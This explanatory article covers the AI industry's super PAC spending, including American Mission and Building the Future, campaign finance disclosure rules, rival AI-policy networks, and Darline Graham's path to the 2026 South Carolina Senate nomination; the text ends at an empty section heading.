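# AI industry super PACs and Darline Graham's defeat in the 2026 South Carolina Senate race

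## What happened in the race, and what is a super PAC?

On November 3, 2026, Democrat Annie Andrews beat Republican Senator Darline Graham, whom she had called "Data Center Darline", in South Carolina's US Senate race. Two super PACs, American Mission and Building the Future, had spent a reported $4.8 million backing Graham. Both have ties to Leading the Future, a political network that favors light regulation of AI and is funded by AI investors and executives. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, this was the AI industry's biggest bet on a general election race that forecasters rated competitive.

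The senator spells her first name Darline, though some reports print "Darlene". The Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees campaign money in federal races, lists her as "GRAHAM, DARLINE" and her campaign committee as "Darline for Senate". A few outlets call her Graham Nordone, as in the Washington Examiner's *Trump super PAC pours $828,000 into South Carolina to boost Graham Nordone* (2026).

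### What a super PAC may and may not do

A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to influence elections. An ordinary PAC can give some of that money to candidates, within legal limits. A super PAC cannot donate to candidates, but in return it can raise and spend unlimited amounts. It can spend that money to support or oppose candidates but cannot coordinate with their campaigns, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025).

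Individuals, corporations, labor unions and other political committees may give unlimited amounts to super PACs, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. Foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations may not give. The ban on contractors matters for technology companies because many of them sell to the government, but their executives may still give their own money.

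This arrangement dates from 2010. Until then, a PAC that wanted to spend more than $1,000 on its own election advertising could take only $5,000 a year from any one person, as an FEC spokeswoman explained in PBS's *new political groups face zero spending and donation limits*. Two court rulings removed the limit. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that preventing corruption does not justify limiting spending that is independent of candidates. A federal appeals court then applied that holding to contributions in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. Contribution limits burden free speech, so the government needs a good enough reason for them, and the reason it gave was preventing corruption. The court reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt, neither does a contribution to a group that does nothing else.

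According to the FEC's summary of *SpeechNow.org*, the court upheld the registration and reporting requirements. A super PAC must still disclose where its money comes from, including the name of anyone who gives more than $200 in a year. In principle, the system replaces contribution limits with disclosure. Most complaints about the system concern how well disclosure works.

### How independent spending differs from a contribution

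A contribution goes to the candidate's campaign, which decides how to use it. An independent expenditure is money that an outside group spends on its own message urging people to vote for or against a named candidate, without coordinating with any campaign. When the group reports the spending, a representative must certify under penalty of perjury that it was independent.

The $4.8 million was of this second kind. Graham could not have used it to pay staff or rent an office, and none of it counts as money she raised. The FEC's *GRAHAM, DARLINE*, a running summary of her campaign's finances, shows about $1.9 million in total receipts. About $724,000 of that came from individuals and $499,500 from other committees such as ordinary PACs. Most of the rest was transferred from another committee authorized to raise money for her. The summary lists outside spending separately and notes that none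 of those funds go to the candidate. Because the $1.9 million is a running total, the exact ratio between the two sums doesn't mean much. But the two kinds of money fall under separate rules, a distinction that news reports tend to blur when they say a candidate "got" millions from a super PAC.

### How a nonprofit can keep donors' names out

A super PAC has to name its donors, but a donor can be a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after a section of the US tax code. Such a group may do some political work and generally does not have to disclose who funds it.

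Suppose a wealthy investor gives $5 million to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which then gives $5 million to a super PAC. The super PAC can meet its own disclosure duty by listing the nonprofit as the source in its report, but a voter who reads the report can't use it to trace the money further back. The usual term for such funds is "dark money."

Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that one nonprofit gave at least $26 million to a group of Democratic super PACs in the 2026 midterms, only weeks after it formed. The super PACs disclosed the nonprofit as the source, but it did not have to name its own donors. A watchdog group has since filed a federal complaint about the nonprofit, so the legality of this case is in dispute.

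Building the Future, one of Graham's two AI backers, was created by Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that had about $50 million on hand when it announced the new super PAC on August 31, according to Curi (2026), in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, ties Build American AI to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. But a 501(c)(4) does not generally have to disclose its donors publicly, so these ties don't show who gave money or how much.

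### When the public learns about spending, and when about donors

Super PACs report to the FEC on two clocks. The fast one covers spending and the slow one covers donors.

Through the 20th day before an election, a super PAC must file a report within 48 hours once its independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports*. Each further $10,000 requires a new report. After that, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports*. For an election on November 3, the stricter period runs from October 15 to November 1, as the FEC's *Disclosing last-minute independent expenditures and contributions* (2020) set out for an earlier election on the same date. An ad that first appears on November 2 or Election Day comes too late for a 48-hour or 24-hour report, so it is disclosed only in the next full report.

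In both periods the clock starts when the ad reaches the public, and not when the group signs the contract or pays for it. The super PAC then has to report

- whom it paid, how much and for what (television ads, say);
- which candidate the spending supported or opposed;
- how much it has spent on that race so far in the calendar year.

A super PAC's spending filing does not have to say where the money came from. On August 24, the day before Graham's primary runoff, the Washington Examiner reported that Make America Great Again Inc., President Trump's super PAC, had spent $827,711.11 on text messages and phone calls supporting her. The filing disclosed the amount but not whose money it was.

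Committees disclose their donors' names in full reports, which cover all the money they took in and paid out over a set period. Many PACs file these reports monthly, and the FEC's *2026 Monthly reports* lists the deadlines. The last three rows of the table below are full reports on that schedule.

| Report | What it covers | Deadline | Names donors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour | Independent spending of $10,000 or more in a race, up to October 14 | 48 hours after the ad appears | No |
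| 24-hour | Independent spending of $1,000 or more in a race, October 15 to November 1 | 24 hours after the ad appears | No |
| October monthly | All money in and out, September 1 to 30 | October 20 | Yes |
| Pre-general | All money in and out, October 1 to 14 | October 22 | Yes |
| Post-general | All money in and out, October 15 to November 23 | December 3 | Yes |

Other PACs file quarterly. Their October report was due on the 15th and covered July through September. They owed a pre-general report only if they gave or spent money on the election in the first half of October, according to the FEC's *Pre- and Post-General Reports (2026)*. The FEC requires every PAC to file a post-general report, whether or not it was active.

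Suppose a donor gives a super PAC $2 million on October 15, and the super PAC spends it all on television ads that start running the next day. The super PAC must report the ads by the end of October 17, so anyone can see the amount and the candidate on the FEC's website that weekend. But the gift arrived one day after the period covered by the pre-general report ended, so the donor's name is not due until December 3, 47 days after the spending became public and a month after the election. If the donor had given the money on October 14, the name would have been due on October 22, 12 days before the vote. If the money had passed through a 501(c)(4), the December report could list only the nonprofit.

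Some groups seem to plan around that date. A super PAC called Our Heritage Matters registered with the FEC on October 15, the first day it could do so without having to name its donors before the election. By November 2 it had spent more than $8 million on 61 races in 18 states, according to *Pop-Up Super PACs with Undisclosed Donors Spent Millions Days Before Midterms* (Cook, 2026). More than $4.4 million of that went to supporting third-party candidates and over $3.5 million to opposing Republicans. The group followed the reporting rules, which let voters look up all of this spending before the election but not who was paying for it. Its website, which discussed American culture and values in general terms, was not much help.

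The gap also opens earlier in the year, because each primary has its own date and a new super PAC can time its launch between reports. By mid-June 2026, super PACs that did not have to reveal their donors before the vote had spent more than $48 million on House and Senate primaries. That was more than double the total at the same point in 2024 and ten times the figure for 2018, according to Politico, as quoted in *Outside Groups Hide Their Sources of Funding* (Goddard, 2026).

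Build American AI announced Building the Future two months before the election, earlier than pop-up super PACs that form in October. If Building the Future was raising and spending money by September, its first full report was due before the vote. But when a super PAC's parent is a 501(c)(4), reporting deadlines are probably the smaller obstacle to finding out who funded it, because the super PAC can file every report on time without revealing the nonprofit's donors.

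### Data centers and federal preemption

Two policy terms come up often in this race. The first is the data center, a large building full of computers. AI companies need these buildings to train their models and run them for users, and the computers use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. One campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle will operate for OpenAI, will span roughly 4 million square feet, according to Ecarma (2026), in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*. That is about 70 American football fields.

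Much of the argument about data centers is over who pays for their power. Groups set up by the industry's trade association run ads saying that data centers cover their own energy costs. Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the nonprofit Union of Concerned Scientists, told Moore that in most cases before regulators, the costs they cover have not included building new power plants. Graham and Andrews disagreed about data centers, and WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina* (2026) describes the issue as still far from settled in the state.

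The other term is federal preemption, which means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. The United States has no comprehensive national AI law, and some states have written their own. New York's RAISE Act, for instance, places safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models. If Congress passed an AI law with a broad preemption clause, New York could no longer enforce any part of its act that the clause covered. The national law could require more of AI companies than the states do now, or it could override the state rules and add few of its own.

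Leading the Future wants a single national rulebook of this sort. Its leaders complain of a "patchwork of regulation", meaning different rules in different states. In December 2025 the Trump White House issued an executive order calling for a national framework that would override existing state protections, and Moore reports that Build American AI applauded the order. Only Congress can pass the law needed to create such a framework.

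Data centers and preemption are separate questions, even though the same network campaigns on both. A county that refuses permission for a new data center is deciding about land, power and water, while a state that requires AI developers to test their models is regulating the product. A voter could easily oppose the data center and have no view on who should write the rules for the software.

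## Who is behind American Mission and Building the Future, and what do they want?

American Mission and Building the Future belong to a network centered on the super PAC Leading the Future. Nearly all the money that Leading the Future has reported came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. American Mission's money can be traced to these donors through public filings. Building the Future's money can't yet be traced, because public trackers still showed no donors to it in early December 2026, a month after the election.

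### How the network fits together

Leading the Future launched on August 25, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025). It has one leader from each party. Zac Moffatt runs the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, and Josh Vlasto used to work for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. In their launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), they promised a mix of super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits. The network now has five main groups.

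| Group | Legal form | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Takes in the large gifts and passes most of the money on |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Supports Republican candidates |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Supports some Democratic candidates and opposes others |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Runs ads and campaigns about AI law and data centers |
| Building the Future | Super PAC | Supports candidates who favor data centers |

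Splitting the work by party lets the same donors send opposite messages to different voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big ad that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior", and neither ad mentioned AI.

Leading the Future does little advertising itself. It gave $10 million to other political committees in 2025, according to its year-end FEC filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, it gave $5 million each to American Mission and Think Big and $3 million to a state-level committee called American Mission Florida, Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It gave American Mission and Think Big another $10 million each in the second quarter, according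 to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Koltai found that the two had received $20 million each by early November.

According to *Leading the Future*, a page in Citation Needed's campaign finance tracker, American Mission raised only about $250,000 from donors other than the group Leading the Future. So almost all the money American Mission spent on Graham was first donated to that group.

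Some of the network's other payments are harder to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

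Build American AI is the network's nonprofit arm. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, was once a vice president at Moffatt's firm, as Moore notes. The group began with a campaign for federal AI rules and planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising in its first months, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. In August 2026, it made data centers a major campaign and announced Building the Future.

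### Who gave the money

Four donors account for all $50.1 million in contributions that Leading the Future reported for 2025:

- Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on August 22.
- Greg Brockman gave $12.5 million on September 12.
- Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million on the same day.
- Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000 on August 22.

Andreessen Horowitz gave a second $25 million on February 11, 2026. Citation Needed puts Leading the Future's total at $75.1 million, so about two-thirds came from the firm and one-third from the Brockmans. The tracker also lists $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway in October 2025. That gift is missing from Leading the Future's report, so it presumably went to one of the affiliated super PACs.

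Some sources give higher totals, and at least one of these seems to result from a counting error. Andreessen Horowitz gave as a partnership, so the FEC report lists a $25 million gift once under the firm's name and again as two halves, attributed to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Adding up every line counts the gift twice. The firm, its founders and the Brockmans gave about $75 million in total. Koltai puts the figure at $125 million, which is exactly the sum if both of the firm's gifts are counted twice.

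The network has also used the $125 million figure for a different total. It said that its super PACs and nonprofits together raised that much in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left at the end of the year, according to NOTUS (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that FEC filings for the same period showed $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million left. The gap may be partly money held by Build American AI, which does not file these reports, and partly pledges that the network counted before the money arrived. For example, the network named Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, as a main donor for 2025, but he does not appear in Leading the Future's report for that year.

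### Brockman's gifts and OpenAI

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in early 2026, but they did not give the full amount. In June 2026 Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had become. The New York Times obtained the message, which Stan (2026) recounts in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

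The filings name the Brockmans, not OpenAI, though news stories often treat Leading the Future as OpenAI's side in a fight with its competitor Anthropic. OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that Brockman's support for Leading the Future was personal. It did not say in that statement whether it had given to nonprofits such as Build American AI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists OpenAI among companies and people who together gave over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups. The center, which advocates stricter campaign finance laws, gives only a combined figure in that passage, so it is not evidence of a particular gift by OpenAI.

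OpenAI's policy positions have also changed. In 2025, both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported a proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The House passed the ban as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed it. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules and backing four California AI bills, some of which it had earlier declined to endorse.

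Some OpenAI employees saw Brockman's giving as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stan cites. In July, a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future.

In September 2025 Brockman also gave $25 million to Make America Great Again Inc., the Trump super PAC that later backed Graham before her runoff. His gift was nearly a quarter of what the group raised between July 1 and December 22, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*. Brockman was therefore a major donor to two operations that helped Graham, but he made both gifts almost a year before the runoff, and neither is evidence that he meant to help her in particular.

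### Who paid for Building the Future?

Building the Future spent about $2.5 million on the 2026 elections, all of it supporting Graham, according to the *Building the Future* page in Transformer's tracker. But it had reported raising nothing as of September 30. It started running ads only in mid-October, according to Citation Needed, so the money probably came in after the period its reports covered.

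The donors are unknown for now. The next full report was due on December 3. Transformer listed no donors on December 1, and Citation Needed still showed $0 raised after the deadline, but a report filed on time with the FEC might take a few days to appear in trackers.

The money most likely came from the super PAC's parent, the nonprofit Build American AI. If so, the original donors will probably remain unknown. Citation Needed says the same core backers fund the whole network, including Building the Future. That is plausible given who set up Building the Future, but the tracker lists no contributions to it that would confirm this.

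Another possibility is that companies that build or operate data centers paid for the ads, though the public record does not yet show that they did. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (2026), described the spending on Graham as the data center industry's first on elections.

Build American AI's announcement named Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin as the first states for its data center campaign, and the group told Curi that it was focusing for now on issues rather than specific races. About six weeks later, its new super PAC was advertising in South Carolina's Senate race.

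### What the network says it wants

Leading the Future hopes to get the single national rulebook it wants by electing candidates from both parties who would support it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Vlasto called for a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI" in an interview for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). He and Moffatt also promised in their launch announcement to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

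These statements are clearer about who should write the rules than about what the rules should require. Critics think the vagueness is deliberate and the real aim is to replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. Vlasto told CNBC that the group does not oppose state laws and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act.

The history of that act is probably the best evidence of what the network will accept. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, sponsored a version with stricter reporting requirements and larger penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken both, which brought the act closer to a California law. Leading the Future supported the weaker version but still spent about $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, largely because he had pushed for the stronger one. The network will accept a state law if it is mild enough and resembles other states' laws. That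 fits neither the claim that the network opposes all regulation nor its own claim to be relaxed about state laws.

Build American AI says it wants data center construction to continue, but that new building "must benefit communities first", according to the announcement that Curi reported. The group cited three states as models: Colorado, whose governor has been enthusiastic about data centers; Georgia, which exempts them from some taxes; and Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott wants companies to pay for their own infrastructure.

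Those models are hard to reconcile, since Georgia's gives companies a tax break, while Abbott's makes them pay more of their own costs and pauses new grid approvals until an audit is done. Build American AI singled out Abbott's approach as the right balance, perhaps because it addresses the complaint that households subsidize data centers through their electricity bills.

### The method copied from Fairshake

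Leading the Future follows the model of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Both groups involve Andreessen Horowitz, which was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Vlasto, who was its spokesman and media strategist, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model. An industry builds a very large fund, uses some of it to punish candidates who want regulation it dislikes, and uses the rest to support allies, or possible allies, in both parties. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost a Senate primary in California, and helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic. Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. CNBC presents the law as a result of the spending. The money may well have helped, but it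 is hard to say how much, because the same election gave the industry a friendly president.

The attacks are mainly meant for other politicians to see, according to Molly White, an independent researcher. Speaking about the Bores race in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR story, she argued that one junior member of Congress would have little influence over AI law, but the winning side could use the result to threaten other candidates. On this view, even unspent money is useful, because a politician thinking about sponsoring an AI bill can see how much is left. In late October, Leading the Future's network still reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny.

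Much of the friendly spending, by contrast, goes to candidates who would probably win anyway, so it buys goodwill more than it changes results. By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, by CNBC's count, but a group can get a record like that just by choosing favorites. Graham's race departed from this pattern. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

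### Public First, the rival network

Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded the group. Like its rival, it has one super PAC for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. A third, Public First PAC, is bipartisan. Koltai found that these groups, too, ran ads friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience, and that the example ads did not mention AI.

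The main structural difference between the two networks is that Leading the Future is a super PAC, while Public First Action, which funds the rival network, is a 501(c)(4). As a result, the public knows less about who funds the rival network, which campaigns for more transparency from AI companies, than about who funds Leading the Future.

Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by June 30, 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its best-known donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic announced gifts of $20 million each on February 12 and July 21.

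Anthropic (2026) said in July that it had made both donations only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence any candidate's election. Some coverage, such as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), described the first gift as money for candidates.

The known figures are consistent with that restriction. Public First Action has sent its three super PACs about $24 million in total, according to the filings Koltai examined. By the end of June it had raised about $60 million from donors other than Anthropic, more than enough to cover those transfers. But outsiders can't check which donors' money it used, because it does not have to publish its accounts. Even if Public First Action follows the restriction, Anthropic's funding for the education work can free more of the other donors'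 money for elections.

Anthropic employees have given directly to the super PACs. Axios reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million in the second quarter. These were personal donations, as Brockman's were.

Anthropic (2026) listed four policies that it and Public First Action both support:

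- rules that make the developers of the most powerful models disclose how they manage risks;
- a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
- export controls on AI chips;
- regulation aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The two networks agree on more than their ads against each other suggest. Both say they want a national framework, and both support some safeguards, such as protections for children online. Their positions on preemption are also closer than they appear. Carson told CNBC that if Washington came up with a comprehensive approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". They disagree about how much Congress must put into a federal law before the states give up their own. Data centers are not on Public First Action's list of shared priorities, so the issue behind Andrews's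 nickname for Graham was never the main dispute between the networks.

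## How did Darline Graham become the Republican candidate?

Darline Graham was not a politician when the AI super PACs began raising money for the 2026 elections. Her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, had already won the Republican nomination for another term when he died on July 11, 2026. Over the next six and a half weeks, the governor appointed her to finish her brother's term, President Trump urged her to run for the next one, and she beat a sitting congressman for the nomination.

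### Why was there a second Republican primary?

Lindsey Graham's death left vacant both his Senate seat, for a term ending on January 3, 2027, and the Republican nomination for the six-year term starting that day, which was on the November ballot. He had won the nomination in the June 9 primary with 57 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

The governor could fill the Senate seat but not the nomination. State law lets him appoint a temporary senator to serve until the January after the next general election, according to the Office of the Governor of South Carolina's *Executive Order No. 2026-16* (2026). The nomination had to go back to the voters because the South Carolina Legislature's *South Carolina Code of Laws* requires a party to hold a special primary if a nominee who won a primary dies. Party leaders can pick a substitute only when the original nominee did not come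 from a primary and there is no time for a convention.

The same law sets the dates. Filing opens on the second Tuesday after the death, which was July 21, and lasts one week. The primary is held on the second Tuesday after filing closes, which was August 11. If nobody wins a majority, the top two candidates meet in a runoff two weeks later, on August 25. The Democratic, Libertarian and Constitution Party candidates kept their places on the November ballot (Folks, 2026, *2026 Senate Special*).

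It was less clear who could vote. South Carolinians do not register by party and can normally choose either primary. Folks's sources said election officials first thought any registered voter could take part, while Republican leaders wanted to exclude people who had voted in June's Democratic primary. Those people could not vote in the special primary, according to the League of Women Voters of Greenville County's *August 11 2026 US Senate Special Republican Primary* (2026). About 367,000 people had voted in the Democratic Senate primary, so the rule excluded a group roughly as large as the electorate that eventually chose Graham.

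### The appointment and Trump's endorsement

Governor Henry McMaster appointed Graham on July 13, and she took the oath the next day. She became the first woman to represent South Carolina in the Senate (Michigan Public, *Darline Graham, the sister of Lindsey Graham, is sworn in*, 2026).

Trump and McMaster gave slightly different accounts of whose idea it was to appoint her. Trump said he had told McMaster that it would be a "fabulous tribute to Lindsey." McMaster said he had asked her in the early hours after her brother's death and told Trump later, according to PBS.

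McMaster seems to have wanted a caretaker. According to PBS, a person familiar with his thinking said he had never contemplated Darline Graham running for the seat. In her statement in the Office of the Governor of South Carolina's *Gov. McMaster Appoints Darline Graham to the U.S. Senate* (2026), she promised hard work "over the next several months."

Trump wanted her to stay longer, and he asked her to run at an Oval Office meeting that week, according to Roll Call (2026). On July 17, before she had agreed, he offered his "Complete and Total Endorsement" in a social media post that ended "RUN, DARLINE, RUN!", Axios (2026) reported. Before the endorsement, he had suggested he might back Representative Russell Fry. Graham entered the race on July 20, the day before filing opened.

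Lindsey Graham had been one of Trump's main allies in the Senate, and Trump may have hoped that Graham's sister Darline would be another, according to *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP nomination to replace her late brother* (Kinnard and Collins, 2026). *Trump's support for Graham's sister stirs GOP backlash in South Carolina* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that by July 30 his choice had caused a backlash among the state's Republicans.

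The endorsement probably helped her a lot. When Emerson College polled likely Republican primary voters on July 14 and 15, just after she took office, 6 percent chose her. Two weeks later, 19 percent did. But she had also declared her candidacy by then, and her brother's funeral had kept the family in the news, so Trump's post can't explain the whole rise.

### What did voters know about her?

Graham, who was 62, had spent nearly 30 years in public service but had never held elected office. She trained in rehabilitation counseling and worked for Clemson University and two state agencies. From 2019 she ran the South Carolina Commission for the Blind, which helps blind and low-vision people find work and live independently.

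Voters who had heard of her mostly knew her from her brother's life story. Their parents died when she was young, and he became her legal guardian. She gave her first campaign speech on August 1, ten days before the primary. She said she had never wanted to be a politician and was "answering President Trump's call to serve," according to ABC News' *Darline Graham promotes Trump's agenda in her political debut* (2026). She argued that her work had taught her the practical effects of federal decisions on budgets and health costs. She mainly promised to support Trump's policies, and she often mentioned co-sponsoring a voting bill he wanted.

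Joe White, a Republican state representative, thought this was too little to go on. In FITSNews' *Who Is Darline Graham?* (2026), published the day after the primary, he asked where she had stood before July on government spending, abortion, guns and immigration. He wanted to know "a whole lot more than their last name" before giving anyone six years in the Senate. White was not neutral, having supported one of Lindsey Graham's challengers in June, but his question was fair. Kinnard and Collins, who covered the race for the Associated Press, also described her political positions as previously unknown.

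Graham had been in office for only four weeks when the primary took place, so her Senate record could not settle the question. The main item in that record was a bill to punish Russia for its war in Ukraine. She joined more than 60 other members in introducing it on July 16, two days after taking the oath, according to *Wicker, Darline Graham, Blumenthal, and Shaheen Introduce Legislation* (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, 2026). The bill would place sanctions on Russian leaders, extend sanctions on Iran, and let the president impose tariffs of up to 100 percent on major buyers of Russian oil and gas, such as China and India.

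The Senate passed the Russia sanctions bill 86 to 11 on August 7, four days before the primary. Graham told her colleagues that Russia could not keep paying for the war without its energy profits (NPR, *Senate passes Russia sanctions bill that was long championed by Lindsey Graham*, 2026). She also presided over the vote (The Pulse of NH, *Senate approves Russia sanctions bill named after Sen. Lindsey Graham*). The House passed the bill 262 to 159 on September 16 (ABC News, *House passes Russia and Iran sanctions bill championed by Sen. Lindsey Graham*, 2026), and Trump signed it two days later (Ruthven, *Trump signs Lindsey Graham Russia-Iran sanctions bill into law*, 2026).

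Lindsey Graham did most of the work on the law that carries his name. He had introduced an earlier version with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and reached a deal with the White House the day before he died. His sister's part showed that she would continue his work and vote with the president, but it showed little about what she would do on an issue where she had neither man's position to follow.

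Darline Graham's weakness on policy became the main story of the runoff. At the only runoff debate, on August 18, a questioner asked whether the United States had a national security interest in Taiwan and the South China Sea. She struggled to answer, then said that "national security is not my thing." Eleven days earlier, she had spoken in the Senate in support of a major foreign policy bill. Her answer contrasted sharply with the reputation of her brother, who had made his name in foreign policy.

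### How she won the nomination

Ten Republicans ran in the special primary. Graham came first with about a third of the vote, well short of a majority, and went into a runoff against Representative Ralph Norman.

| Candidate | August 11 primary | August 25 runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham | 109,881 (32.8%) | 193,486 (52.4%) |
| Ralph Norman | 82,627 (24.6%) | 175,412 (47.6%) |
| Russell Fry | 65,955 (19.7%) | |
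| Mark Sanford | 50,136 (14.9%) | |
| Six others | 26,956 (8.0%) | |

Norman was vice chair of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, and had finished third in June's primary for governor. He argued that Republicans should choose someone with a record. Senators Rick Scott of Florida and Mike Lee of Utah supported him, and later so did Nikki Haley, the state's former governor. But he had backed Haley against Trump in the 2024 presidential primary and had at first refused to vote for Trump's main tax and spending bill. Graham's side cited that refusal to question his loyalty.

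By then, most of South Carolina's Republican leaders supported Graham, including McMaster and the state's other senator, Tim Scott. Fry endorsed her after losing the primary, in which he had done best in the eight counties he represents in Congress, according to PBS. Trump then held a rally in Myrtle Beach, in Fry's district, on August 21. He asked the crowd to "pretend, please, that I'm on the ballot," according to WCCB Charlotte's *Trump urges South Carolinians to make Sen. Darline Graham the GOP nominee*. He had already held a telephone rally on the eve of the primary, and he planned another for the eve of the runoff.

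Trump's super PAC, Make America Great Again Inc. (MAGA Inc.), also stepped in the day before the runoff, spending roughly $828,000 on texts and calls. This was its largest independent expenditure of 2026 up to then, according to the Washington Examiner, but only about 0.2 percent of the roughly $400 million Trump said the group had stockpiled. Trump had reason to want a win, since ten candidates he had endorsed had already lost primaries that year. A poll by the Republican firm Trafalgar Group, finished the day before the vote, had Graham and Norman tied at 48 percent.

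Last-day texts and calls can remind supporters to vote, but they leave little time to change anyone's mind. The television advertising ran longer and cost more. The two sides spent over $5 million on ads during the runoff, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact cited in Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff*. Graham's own campaign had spent only about $1.3 million in total by mid-October, so outside groups probably paid for much of the advertising on her side. American Mission was among the groups that spent money to help her in the runoff. Norman, a wealthy developer, put more than $1 million of his own money into his campaign in the final week. One of his ads told voters that "this election is not for sale."

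Graham won the runoff by 52.3 percent to 47.7 percent in the early count reported by the Washington Examiner's *South Carolina Democrat launches first ad after Graham Nordone’s runoff victory*. Her final margin was slightly wider, at about 18,000 votes, but smaller than her first-round lead of 27,000. Even with Trump's rally and Fry's endorsement, Graham added about 84,000 votes between the rounds while Norman added about 93,000, so she won the nomination largely because of her first-round lead.

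Robert Tropiano, who voted early near the site of Trump's rally, told Kinnard and Collins that the president's support for Graham was enough for him. Mike Sellers of Rock Hill chose Norman, partly because of Graham's inexperience, and did not think having a senator for a brother should give her "an easy pass in." Nearly half of runoff voters had chosen her opponent, and she had ten weeks to win them over before November.

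### Who was Annie Andrews?

By then, the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, had been running for more than a year. Andrews, a pediatrician from Charleston, entered the race on May 29, 2025 (Kinnard, 2025, *Meet Dr. Annie Andrews*). She had run for the House in 2022, in a district along the state's southern coast, and lost to the Republican Nancy Mace by 14 points. She later stopped practicing at the Medical University of South Carolina and started a political group that works on problems affecting children, such as gun violence and poverty.

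Her Senate campaign refused PAC money, though outside groups could still spend independently to help her. She had raised about $6.5 million by the end of March 2026 and won the Democratic primary in June with 61.5 percent of the vote.

Andrews had designed her campaign to beat Lindsey Graham. When she entered the race, she said he had changed his position on nearly every issue and had done little for the state in 22 years. Neither charge could work against his sister, who had few known positions and had held office for only a few weeks. Andrews released her first general election ad the day after the runoff.

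### Why was Graham the favorite?

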